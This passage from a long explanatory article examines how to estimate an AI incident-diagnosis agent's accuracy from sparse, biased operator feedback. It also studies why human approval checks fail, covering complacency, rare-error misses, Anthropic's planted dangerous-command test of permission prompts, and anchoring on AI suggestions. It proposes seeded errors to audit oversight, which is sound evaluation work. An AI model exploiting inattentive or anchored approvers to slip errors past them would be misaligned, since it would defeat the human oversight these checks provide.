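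In experiments with real customer-service conversations and partly simulated data, this approach made the bounds about 89% narrower. The same reduction would shrink the shop's range from 98 points to about 11. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong also checked the key assumption on their data and found that, given a customer's true rating, the language model's score added little or nothing to predictions of who would respond. This finding may not hold for outages. If engineers dismiss the obviously wrong diagnoses and leave the subtly wrong ones unrated, the unrated errors will look more convincing than the rated ones, and the method will overstate the agent's accuracy.

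### What the standard corrections assume

Survey statisticians have several ways to get a single estimate from incomplete data. Each one needs something that the clicks don't provide.

Inverse-probability weighting counts each verdict enough times to represent similar cases without one. If the shop knew that its response rates were 1% for approvals and 5% for dismissals, it could count each approval 100 times and each dismissal 20 times and get the right answer. Normally, though, analysts estimate the chance of a response from recorded facts such as the hour, the service and the team. This works if verdicts are missing at random given those facts. If the shop knows only that 1.8% of investigations get a verdict, every verdict receives the same weight and the estimate stays at 44%.

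Post-stratification relies on the same assumption but applies it within each group. Suppose half of the 10,000 investigations concern failed builds, where the agent is right 90% of the time, and half concern outages, where it is right 70% of the time. Operators respond to 5% of the builds and 1% of the outages, whether or not the agent was right. Their verdicts include 225 approvals out of 250 on builds and 35 out of 50 on outages, so the overall approval rate is 87%. Weighting each group's rate by its share of all investigations gives the correct figure, 80%. But if engineers dealing with an outage are also more likely to respond when the agent is wrong, the approval rate on outages will understate the agent's accuracy, and reweighting the groups will not correct that.

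The economist James Heckman published a model in 1979 that doesn't require data to be missing at random. It has one equation for whether a person responds and another for the outcome. Both include unmeasured influences, such as how irritated an engineer was, which the model assumes follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. The estimated correlation between the unmeasured influences in the two equations shows how far responders differ from everyone else, and the model uses it to adjust the result. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong object that these assumptions are strong and may be wrong.

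The Heckman approach is more credible when something changes the chance of a response without affecting correctness. A company could arrange this by showing a reminder on randomly chosen suggestions, since a reminder can't change whether a finished diagnosis is right. If the reminder raises coverage from 2% to 20% and the approval rate climbs from 44% to 70%, the extra verdicts must have come from better suggestions than the usual verdicts did. This test takes little effort and shows the direction of the bias in the ordinary record, though not the accuracy of the suggestions that still have no verdict.

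Sensitivity analysis gives up on a single estimate and asks how the answer changes with the assumption. The odds formula makes this simple for the shop's 44%:

| How much more often wrong suggestions get a verdict | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|
| One-fifth as often | 14% |
| Equally often | 44% |
| Twice as often | 62% |
| 3 times as often | 71% |
| 5 times as often | 80% |
| 10 times as often | 89% |

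Analysts can also assume that the missing cases differ from the observed ones by a fixed amount, as *Analysis of Missingness Scenarios for Observational Health Data* describes. If the shop's unrated suggestions were correct 20 percentage points more often than the rated ones, overall accuracy would be 64%.

*A comparison of missing data approaches for linear regression* recommends trying a range of plausible values and looking for a tipping point, the value at which the conclusion changes. If the shop requires the agent to be right at least 90% of the time before it can act alone, a 44% approval rate would be consistent with that accuracy only if wrong suggestions received verdicts more than 11 times as often as right ones. A manager who finds that implausible can refuse to let the agent act alone without knowing its exact accuracy. For a target of 70%, the tipping point is about 3, and reasonable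 people could disagree about whether the true ratio is above or below it.

### A correction designed for feedback buttons

Morandi and Viswanathan try to resolve this with general knowledge about how people use feedback buttons. They tested their approach on UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI answers that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. They took 20,000 answers and counted the 62.5% that scored 7 or more as good. Their software then sorted the questions into 18 topics and dropped about half of the answers because they didn't fit any topic.

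Next, they hid the scores and simulated user feedback. Satisfied users responded at rates between 2% and 12%, depending on the topic. In the main simulation, dissatisfied users were between 1 and 10 times as likely to respond, also depending on the topic. The raw approval rate was 26%, which was 36 points too low. Weighting by topic raised it only to 38%, because much of the distortion was within topics.

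They also fitted five Bayesian models, which combine data with priors, statements of which values are plausible before anyone looks at the data. Four of the models had only vague priors about response rates and missed the truth by 22 to 33 points. The fifth had informed priors: about 7% of satisfied users respond, and dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to. It estimated 55%, an error of about 8 points. Morandi and Viswanathan then varied the strength of the bias:

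| Largest ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied response rates | Error of the raw average (points) | Error with informed priors (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 to 1 | 18.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 to 1 | 36.3 | 7.7 |
| 30 to 1 | 43.0 | 12.9 |

The abstract summarises these results as 25 to 43 points for the raw average and 4 to 13 for the informed model. The figure of 25 doesn't match the paper's results, which give 2.5 points for the raw average when satisfied and dissatisfied users respond equally often. In that case the correction made the estimate worse, because the priors assume a bias that wasn't there.

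With strong bias, the improvement is large, but the model's estimate is still very uncertain. Its 95% interval in the main simulation ran from 38% to 72%. When Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the simulation 50 times, the interval contained the true value every time and was typically 40 percentage points wide. A company couldn't use such a wide interval to decide whether an agent is reliable enough to act alone.

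### How much of the answer comes from the priors

The share of all answers that get a thumbs up equals the share that are good multiplied by the response rate of satisfied users. In the main simulation, 16.7% of answers got feedback and 26.2% of that feedback was positive, so 4.4% of all answers got a thumbs up. Even without a model, dividing 4.4% by 7%, the prior's central value for satisfied users' response rate, gives 62%, which is almost exactly the true share of good answers.

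The division works because the prior's central value, 7%, matches the average response rate of satisfied users in the simulation, where rates were spread evenly between 2% and 12%. With a central value of 5%, the same division would give 87%, and with 10% it would give 44%. The actual model estimates 55% rather than 62% because it treats the 7% as approximate and also uses the prior about dissatisfied users. But it did well largely because its prior was centered on nearly the right response rate.

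A real company doesn't know how often satisfied users respond. Morandi and Viswanathan say it can get what it needs from a dashboard, but the dashboard shows the share of all answers that got a thumbs up. To work out the response rate of satisfied users from that share, the company also needs to know what fraction of users were satisfied. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest assuming 50%, which makes the response rate twice the thumbs-up rate.

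This assumption determines the result. If 0.8% of the shop's suggestions get a thumbs-up, the shortcut sets the response rate for correct suggestions at 1.6%, and dividing 0.8% by 1.6% gives an accuracy of 50%. Any other thumbs-up rate also gives 50%. Morandi and Viswanathan deny that the procedure is circular, partly on the grounds that their priors are wide enough to absorb a wrong guess. Wide priors do produce a wide interval that may well include the true 80%, but they don't move the central estimate away from 50%.

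The method makes more sense for tracking changes. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend setting the priors once, from a historical period, and keeping them fixed as long as the buttons stay the same. If thumbs up later become more common and people's habits haven't changed, the answers have probably improved. To learn how good the answers were originally, the company needs response rates from cases where it knows whether the answer was good. It also needs people to click truthfully, which is an assumption built into the model.

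Morandi and Viswanathan cite a real deployment as evidence that the problem is serious in practice. Its raw approval rate was 34%, and its "recovered" quality was 83%. The figures come from Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*, a defensive publication (a public disclosure meant to stop others from patenting an invention). Morandi is an author of both documents, and the later paper reports no independent check of the 83%. For both figures to be right, dissatisfied users must have responded about 9.5 times as often as satisfied ones. That is possible, but well above the 1.5 to 6 times that Morandi and Viswanathan describe as typical. The example shows how much a correction can change a score, but checking whether the corrected score is accurate would require a set of independently judged answers.

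### Following up a random sample

A company can avoid most of these assumptions by finding out about some of the missing cases. *Survey estimation under informative nonresponse with follow up* presents this as an option for surveys in which the missing-at-random assumption seems unjustified. The idea goes back to Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, who in 1946 considered a survey in which some people don't return a mailed questionnaire. They proposed sending interviewers to a random sample of those people and combining the two sets of answers:

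estimate = (n1 × y1 + n0 × y2) / n

Here n1 is the number of people who replied at first and y1 is their average answer, n0 is the number who didn't reply and y2 is the average answer in the follow-up sample, and n is the total number of people. Because the follow-up sample is chosen at random, its members can represent the others who didn't reply.

The shop has 180 investigations with a verdict and 9,820 without. Suppose it picks 200 of the 9,820 at random, has engineers establish what happened, and finds that the agent was right in 161 of them, or 80.5%. The estimate for all 10,000 is then 80%, with a margin of error of between 5 and 6 points. These 200 checks narrow the range from 98 points to about 11, and the shop doesn't have to assume anything about why operators click.

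The estimate still assumes that the 180 existing clicks are correct, and checking them would require a separate, independent audit. Because coverage is so low, however, the estimate depends almost entirely on the random sample, and correcting the clicks would change it by less than 2 points even if every one were wrong.

The follow-up also implies that the agent made about 7,985 correct suggestions, of which operators approved 80, and about 2,015 wrong ones, of which they dismissed 100. From this the shop can estimate the response rates that Morandi and Viswanathan's model requires, which are 1% for correct suggestions and 5% for wrong ones. As long as the buttons and the operators' habits stay the same, the shop can use these rates to interpret next month's clicks.

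*Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (Smith, 2009) describes a large follow-up of this kind. Researchers mailed questionnaires about hospital work to some 100,000 nurses in California and 65,000 in Pennsylvania. Only 27% replied in California and 39% in Pennsylvania. The researchers then offered money and a shorter questionnaire to a random sample of 1,300 nurses who hadn't replied, and 91% of them answered.

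The new respondents differed from the original ones in several ways. In California, 11% were men and 16% were Filipino, compared with 6% and 10% of the original respondents. Yet in each state both groups gave their hospitals the same average score, 2.18 in California and 2.33 in Pennsylvania. Their answers to some other questions differed, and the new respondents in Pennsylvania reported somewhat more burnout. So the overall rejection rate at Stanford isn't necessarily misleading just because nurses and residents there submit ratings at different rates. As Smith points out, the researchers needed the follow-up to learn that the hospital scores were unbiased.

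Hansen and Hurwitz assumed that everyone in the follow-up sample would respond. Neusy, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Non-response follow-up for business surveys*, consider this unrealistic now that people and businesses are increasingly reluctant to answer. In their simulations of follow-ups on a fixed budget, it was best to choose a sample small enough to pursue every member fully, because a larger sample left more cases unresolved. They also advise drawing the sample only after the ordinary replies have stopped coming in. Statistics Canada has used the general approach in two rounds of the Canadian Social Survey, limiting follow-up calls to a random subsample (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024, *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys*).

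The cause of an outage may be impossible to establish once the logs have expired or somebody has restarted the machine. These cases are unlikely to be typical, since the outages that experienced engineers can't explain are probably also the ones the agent gets wrong, so the shop shouldn't replace them with easier cases. If 20 of its 200 investigations end without an answer, it can calculate the estimate twice, counting the agent as right in all 20 and then as wrong in all 20. The two results will be about 10 percentage points apart, before sampling error. Sampling 100 outages while the evidence is fresh would narrow that gap more than adding another 200 old ones.

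## Whether an approval means the operator checked

Suppose the online shop makes engineers press Approve or Dismiss before they can close a ticket. Every closed ticket then has a verdict, but a tired engineer has a reason to press whichever button closes the ticket fastest. If engineers approve tickets without checking, the complete record may be no better a measure of accuracy than a sparse one.

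### Why checking costs more than approving

An operator can approve a diagnosis in a second, but checking whether it is right can take as long as making it. *Why do agents need agent evals?*, a guide from Resolve AI, which sells agents for on-call work, explains that an engineer has to redo the investigation, with knowledge of that particular system, to check an agent's answer.

Checking the facts in a report is much easier than checking its conclusion. The shop's engineer could have confirmed within a minute that there was a deployment at 2:20 and that it changed the database settings. To learn that the deployment was harmless, the engineer would have had to look for a different cause and find the reporting job.

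Wrong diagnoses also tend to look like right ones. In *PACE-LM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested language models on cloud incidents, and the best, GPT-4, named the correct root cause 43.4% of the time. They warned that wrong answers were "usually correct-looking", so engineers couldn't spot them at first sight. Agents have improved greatly since then, but that doesn't make their remaining mistakes easier to spot, because the crude errors were probably the first to go.

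### What reliable automation does to attention

Psychologists call it complacency when people who supervise a reliable machine stop watching it closely. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the first experimental evidence that it harms performance. People whose only task was to monitor the system detected its failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a later review, found that complacency arises when other work competes for people's attention. An engineer in the middle of an outage nearly always has other work to do. The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't overcome it.

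*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports an experiment that closely resembles on-call work with an agent. The researchers trained 56 engineering students to look after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, the students had to identify the fault and order the right repair while also doing two smaller tasks. Fourteen students worked alone, and the other 42 had an automated aid that named the fault. The researchers told these 42 that the aid was reliable but imperfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. For most faults, two to four instrument readings were enough to check the diagnosis.

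The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Without the aid, 13 of the 14 students identified the fault, so it wasn't especially hard.

Only 7 of those 18 students had skipped a reading they needed to expose the mistake. The other 11 had opened all the necessary readings and accepted the diagnosis anyway. Manzey and colleagues suspect that many of them looked at the numbers without taking them in. Students who caught the error had slowed down when the readings didn't fit, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than usual. A second experiment suggested that some people may also notice the contradiction and still side with the machine, which is closer to anchoring than to rubber-stamping.

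The students also checked less when checking took more work. For the simplest faults, they opened 98% of the necessary readings. For the hardest, where they also had to operate the system to tell two possible causes apart, they completed 91% of the necessary steps. Both rates are high, but the students had just received a warning and needed only a few clicks. An on-call engineer who has to read logs for an hour has much more reason to skip a step.

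### Why people miss rare errors

A good agent is rarely wrong, and people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search simulated luggage for target objects. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, as Chen and Howe (2016) recount in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Later experiments found that in easy searches, some of the misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing "absent". Letting people correct their last answer removed those misses, but it didn't help in harder searches.

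The effect seems to occur in professional work too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones to the everyday work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. The two settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the later session was an experiment. But Evans and colleagues point out that people should, if anything, try harder when they believe the patients are real.

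Agents are wrong more often than 1% of the time, so the low-prevalence effect may be weaker in their operators. But targets don't have to be extremely rare for the effect to occur. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for simple letter shapes that were present in 10% of displays and missed about three in ten of them. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches at 10% and 50% prevalence in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

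A particular kind of error can also be much rarer than errors in general. An agent that is wrong in one case out of ten may confuse a locked table with a bad deployment in only one case out of a thousand. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study of a game in which players look for 78 illegal items in luggage. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

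Judging a diagnosis differs from searching a picture, and an on-call engineer also gets feedback that a baggage screener doesn't. If the rollback fails to stop the outage, the mistake becomes obvious without any checking. The dangerous cases are those like the shop's, where the problem goes away by itself.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of approvals for an AI agent. Claude Code is a programming agent that can ask its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

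Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also reports that, in ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Plans come up less often, and the person reading one probably has an opinion about how to do the work. People may reject a sound plan because they want something else, so the 39% rejection rate isn't evidence that they catch mistakes in plans.

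The 13.6% is a poor estimate of the share of wrong diagnoses an on-call engineer would catch. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, and may have assumed that nothing there could do real damage. Anthropic also published the figures in support of a product change, when it announced that an automated check would replace most of these prompts by default. The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall rate, because Anthropic doesn't say how many testers had seen 50 prompts, and those who had may have been the fastest to click from the start.

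The task was also different. A programmer deciding whether to permit a command can often tell that it is dangerous by reading it. A wrong diagnosis is not recognisable in the same way, which suggests that operators would catch fewer errors. But an engineer gets one report per incident instead of dozens of prompts an hour, and has a broken service to repair, which suggests that they would catch more. The students in Manzey and colleagues' study, whose task was closer to diagnosis, caught 57% of the wrong answers. Neither figure should go into a formula as if it described a particular company's engineers, but both show that people can approve many errors they had the means to catch.

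### How unchecked approvals compress the score

To see what this does to a dashboard, suppose that every suggestion gets a verdict and that operators approve all the correct ones. Let p be the share of suggestions that are correct and c the share of wrong ones that operators catch. The only dismissals are the errors they catch, so:

approval rate = 1 − c × (1 − p)

The table applies the formula to two imaginary agents, one correct 80% of the time and the other 90%. The catch rates come from the two experiments.

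| Share of errors caught | Approval of the 80% agent | Approval of the 90% agent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 10.0 |
| 57% (students with a diagnostic aid) | 88.6% | 94.3% | 5.7 |
| 13.6% (all of Anthropic's testers) | 97.3% | 98.6% | 1.4 |
| 5% (testers after 50 or more prompts) | 99.0% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

The second agent makes half as many mistakes as the first, but when operators catch 13.6% of mistakes, its approval rate is only 1.4 points higher. The gap shrinks in proportion to the catch rate, and a smaller gap is harder to tell from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the shop would need about 200 verdicts on each agent if operators caught every mistake, but about 1,700 at a catch rate of 13.6%.

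Collecting more verdicts can't correct for a change in the share of errors that operators catch. Suppose the shop's agent is right 80% of the time, and the operators catch 17% of its errors at first but only 5% after a few months of routine approvals. The agent's approval rate rises from 96.6% to 99.0% although the agent hasn't improved. That rise is larger than the one the shop would see if operators caught a steady 13.6% of errors and it switched to an agent that is right 90% of the time. If the shop then tested the better agent with new operators who caught 17% of errors, its approval rate would be 98.3%, and it would look slightly worse than the old agent.

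If the research on rare targets carries over, operators may catch a smaller share of an agent's errors as the agent improves. Suppose they catch 30% of errors when the agent is right 80% of the time, but only 15% when it is right 90% of the time, because they have come to expect it to be right. Dismissals then fall from 6% to 1.5% of all suggestions. A manager who treated dismissals as errors would conclude that the agent makes a quarter as many mistakes as before, when it actually makes half as many.

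### When a high approval rate is deserved

A large part of the reason operators approve 97% of permission prompts must be that nearly all the proposed actions are good. Anthropic grants that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Many of a programming agent's commands only read a file or run a test, so someone who checked each one carefully would still approve almost all of them.

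The approval rate alone can't show whether operators checked the suggestions. A 97% approval rate means that 97% of the suggestions were correct if operators catch every error, but 78% if they catch 13.6% of errors. The record of clicks would look the same in both cases.

Asking operators whether they check wouldn't help much either, since the 11 students who opened every necessary reading could have sincerely said that they checked. The two companies differ in how their operators respond to suggestions that somebody else knows to be wrong. A company can find such suggestions by later investigating a random sample of those approved, or it can plant wrong suggestions itself. If operators catch few of them, the agent may still be excellent, but the approvals aren't evidence that it is.

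### Response time as a sign of checking

Companies already record when the agent posted its report and when the operator approved it, and a very short delay between the two is evidence that the operator didn't check the report. Nobody can read a page of evidence and test its conclusion in four seconds. An expert might recognise a familiar fault that quickly, but they would be judging from memory, not checking this incident. The share of approvals that arrive too fast for anyone to have read the report is therefore a rough minimum for the share that went unchecked.

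A long delay before an approval is less useful than a short one for judging whether the operator checked. The shop's engineer took 25 minutes to approve the report but spent them on the rollback, not on looking for another cause. Other operators leave the page open while they answer messages. Records of which logs the operator opened are somewhat better evidence, but by that measure most of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis would also count as having checked.

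The design of the button also affects the delay. One version of Manzey and colleagues' aid carried out the whole repair as soon as the student confirmed the diagnosis. Students using it took about 21 seconds to order the correct repair, while those who had to do more of the repair themselves took about 28, although the diagnoses were the same. If the shop added a one-click rollback, response times would probably fall even if the diagnoses got no better.

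It may be most useful to compare how long the same operator takes to approve the agent's work on different incidents. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent more time on each reading than they had on the earlier, correct ones. An operator whose delay never varies, however strange the incident, may not be reading closely. But a company shouldn't require operators to wait before they can approve. In experiments cited by Chen and Howe and by Becker and colleagues, a forced delay failed to cure the tendency to miss rare targets. With a required wait, the company would also lose the information it used to get from short delays.

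### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Airports have long tested screeners' attention by planting fake threats. Becker and colleagues describe Threat Image Projection, a system that many countries require for baggage screening. The software adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. When the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly performance falls below a set standard have to take extra training. The performance data are classified, so outsiders can't learn how many planted threats screeners miss.

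For an AI agent, the equivalent is a seeded error, a suggestion that the company knows is wrong and inserts to see whether the operator notices. Seeded errors measure how often operators approve wrong suggestions, which the click record doesn't show. A small number of them can show whether operators check at all. If operators catch 14 out of 100, the true catch rate is probably between 8% and 22%, far below what careful checking would achieve.

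Knowing only that operators dismiss between 8% and 22% of an agent's wrong suggestions is too imprecise to recover the agent's accuracy. With an approval rate of 97%, accuracy could be anywhere from the low 60s to 86%. Even that range assumes that operators never dismiss a correct suggestion. If they dismissed 2% of the correct suggestions and 14% of the wrong ones, the same approval rate would mean that the agent was right 92% of the time.

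The result also depends on which errors the company plants. If the planted error attributes a fault to a server that the shop doesn't own, most engineers will catch it, and the test will make them look more careful than they are. The best source of errors is probably the agent's own past mistakes. Last month's report on the deployment, which misled a real engineer, is more realistic than anything a manager would invent. Even so, old mistakes can't represent the kinds that nobody has discovered.

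Seeding can change the behaviour it measures. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, people found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a target. In one experiment, detection of the kind of target that appeared in most of the extra displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. People improved even without feedback, apparently because they came to expect more targets. For a kind of target that the extra displays seldom contained, the overall rise was too small to distinguish from chance.

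Operators may also become too suspicious. When Chen and Howe raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, volunteers found more of the targets but also reported more that weren't there. An operator who expects planted errors may dismiss more correct diagnoses, which would lower the approval rate without any change in the agent. Evans and colleagues avoided most of this problem by planting cases so slowly that the share of cancers rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case.

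### Why live incidents are the wrong place for seeded errors

A planted gun takes up a few seconds of a screener's time, and Anthropic's planted command could not run. Planting a false diagnosis during a live outage is more dangerous because the engineer may act on it. While they roll back the wrong deployment, customers can't pay, and the test could use up the service's whole downtime allowance for the quarter. The rollback could also cause a new fault. Measuring operators does not justify these risks, and telling the engineer the truth after they click is too late if they have already started the repair.

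Evans and colleagues' study shows how much preparation it can take to plant test cases safely. A hospital ethics board approved the study, and the radiologists gave written consent. The researchers invented names and patient numbers for the planted cases and kept the readings out of the official records. If a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on a planted case, the researchers revealed that it was part of the study, so nobody tried to call in a fictitious patient.

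A company can follow the same principles by planting errors where a delay does little harm, such as in reports on failed builds that nobody is waiting for, and revealing each one as soon as the operator clicks and before any fix runs. It can also replay closed incidents as drills. Operators should know in advance that some suggestions will be false, though not which ones. Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the planted targets because they thought nobody could deceive professional radiologists in a real clinic. An engineer who discovers a secret test may also stop trusting the agent's correct reports, and Manzey and colleagues found that a single failure affects people more strongly than a run of correct answers.

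The results are safer for judging the process than individuals. An engineer who is shown five seeded errors in a year and misses four may be careless or unlucky. A company that punishes misses will also teach its staff to dismiss anything doubtful.

Drills also probably overstate how often engineers catch wrong diagnoses, because people who know they are in an exercise are likely to be more alert than they would be at 3 a.m. Similarly, the radiologists missed fewer cancers in the session they knew was an experiment. The shop should therefore treat the catch rate from a drill as a likely upper limit. If its engineers approve most of the wrong diagnoses in a drill, it has no reason to expect better from them during an outage.

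## Whether seeing the agent's answer changes the verdict

Suppose the shop's engineer had checked the facts in the report before approving it and found them all correct. The engineer would still have looked only at what the report mentioned. Someone who hadn't read it might have started with the database and found the reporting job.

This pull is called anchoring, a term the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced in 1974 after showing that even an uninformative number can draw people's estimates toward it. Unlike rubber-stamping, anchoring can affect operators who do examine the case.

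Timing can expose a reviewer who accepts answers without checking them, but it does little to reveal anchoring, because an anchored reviewer can take as long as anyone else. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021), 21 students sorted tweets about pandemic measures, and 14 of them saw labels suggested by a language model. One student accepted almost every suggestion and spent less than a second on each, while the others took at least seven seconds per tweet. The researchers discarded that student's labels.

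### Judging the same cases with and without the answer

Careful operators agree with an agent when it is right, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show how much the agent influences them. To isolate the influence, researchers have people judge the same cases with and without seeing the agent's answer. The answer is equally accurate both times, so apart from chance and differences between the people, any rise in agreement must come from seeing it. If engineers who have read the agent's report name the same cause as the agent in 85 of 100 incidents, and similar engineers who haven't read it do so in 60, the report changed at least 25 answers. Judging whether those changes were improvements requires knowing the true causes.

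Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, used this design to study parsers, programs that link each word in a sentence to the word it depends on and name the relation, such as subject or object. Researchers often create the correct answers for testing parsers by having people fix the mistakes in one parser's output.

Five MIT students did the labelling. They had trained for two months and then worked on a similar project for five months. For each of 360 sentences, one student wrote the labels from scratch and another corrected them. A third student corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. The students who made corrections didn't know whether a person or a program had written the labels. They also had to mark every word as approved or corrected, so they couldn't approve a sentence by doing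 nothing.

Berzak and colleagues then scored both parsers against all three sets of labels. The score is the percentage of words for which the parser's link and relation both match the labels.

| Labels made by correcting | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A student's work | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers were practically tied on the human-made labels, but each clearly won on the labels that came from its own output. Each parser's answers were the same in every row, so only the labels can explain the difference.

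Some of the extra points were deserved, because the human-made labels had mistakes too. Where the sets of labels disagreed, the fifth student ranked the options without knowing where they came from. On the links between words, this student preferred the human-made label to the Turbo-based one 64% of the time and to the RBG-based one 61% of the time, so the labels made by correcting a parser's output were usually worse. They did worst when a student had approved an answer that only one parser had given. In those cases, the fifth student preferred the human-made label about four times out of five.

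Anchoring also makes reviewers agree with each other more. Berzak and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which people agreed on 92.8% of labels when they labelled words from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. If two engineers both read the agent's report and both blame the deployment, their verdicts are not fully independent.

### Experts and crowdworkers with a language model

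Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, ran a similar test with four policy experts. The experts read transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India and marked which of 20 topics each paragraph covered. Each expert labelled one transcript alone and another with GPT-4's suggestions. For each of the four transcripts, one expert worked alone and a different expert had the suggestions.

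Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, on which 0% is what chance would produce and 100% is perfect agreement. The experts' average agreement with GPT-4 was 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. Agreement rose for all four experts, but by only 3 points for one and by 55 for another. With so few people and documents, the size of the average effect is very uncertain.

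The experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. Some of the rise may therefore come from experts accepting suggestions with less checking.

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara hired 410 crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online for pay, to label quotes from community conversations. In the main experiment, the workers read 200 quotes from New Yorkers talking about COVID-19 and chose among 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people judged each quote in each condition, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Speed doesn't explain the results, because workers who saw a model's suggestions took no less time than those who didn't. They also failed simple comprehension questions no more often.

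Schroeder and colleagues graded the models by their F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's labels that people also chose, and recall is the share of people's labels that the model also chose. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama, a rival model, went from 0.44 to 0.79, though neither model had improved. Putting the average precision and recall from Choi and colleagues' experts into the formula gives a comparable jump for GPT-4, from about 0.50 without suggestions to 0.75 with them.

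The suggestions influenced crowdworkers even when they were marked as coming from an AI. People working alone chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 suggested. When the suggestions were visible, the share was 81% to 87%, whether they were plain, marked as coming from AI, or shown as labels already highlighted on the screen. The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about New Yorkers. People working alone found 4 quotes in which somebody based a vaccine decision on data, while those with suggestions found 19.

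### Pathologists against the clock

On-call engineers are usually in a hurry, but none of these experiments put participants under time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) did, with 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they saw the same images again with an AI's estimate. In each round, they had only 10 seconds each for half the images.

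Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted mixture of the person's earlier estimate and the AI's. Without a time limit, the person's own estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's 0.41. With the limit, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. The AI's estimate had less influence when it was worse than the person's, but it still had some. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

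The researchers also counted how often a wrong AI estimate seemed to overturn a right answer. A 25% tumour share is the cutoff for deciding whether a sample is suitable for a certain genetic test. In 38 of 560 judgements (7%), a participant's unaided estimate was on the correct side of the cutoff, but their estimate after seeing the AI's was on the wrong side, as the AI's was. This happened equally often with and without the time limit, but the average error was 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it.

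These figures probably overstate the influence somewhat. Everybody did the unaided round first, and nobody repeated it without the AI. People who repeat a difficult estimate after two weeks sometimes change their minds anyway, and their new estimates may land nearer the AI's simply because both tend toward the truth. The comparison between hurried and unhurried judgements is less affected by this problem, and it suggests that an engineer under pressure would rely on the agent more, although a 10-second countdown is only a crude imitation of an outage.

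### When nobody knows the answer

Five experiments with 3,132 people suggest that an agent's report may make operators less willing to say "I don't know" when that is the honest verdict. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked participants about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so that following it couldn't be a sensible way to save effort.

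In the experiment closest to an unrequested incident report, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Participants declined to answer 35% of the time without it and 1% of the time with it. When they gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they declined 39% and 7% of the time, respectively. An earlier experiment in the series also measured confidence. When no money was at stake, participants who could consult the AI answered correctly about a third as often as those who could not, yet their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for the others.

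Film trivia is very different from an engineer's own system, and the participants were members of the public. Still, a company that adds an "undetermined" button to record uncertainty can't assume that operators will press it as often as they should. If they can already see the agent's report, they may think they know the answer when they don't.

### Why the old agent has an advantage

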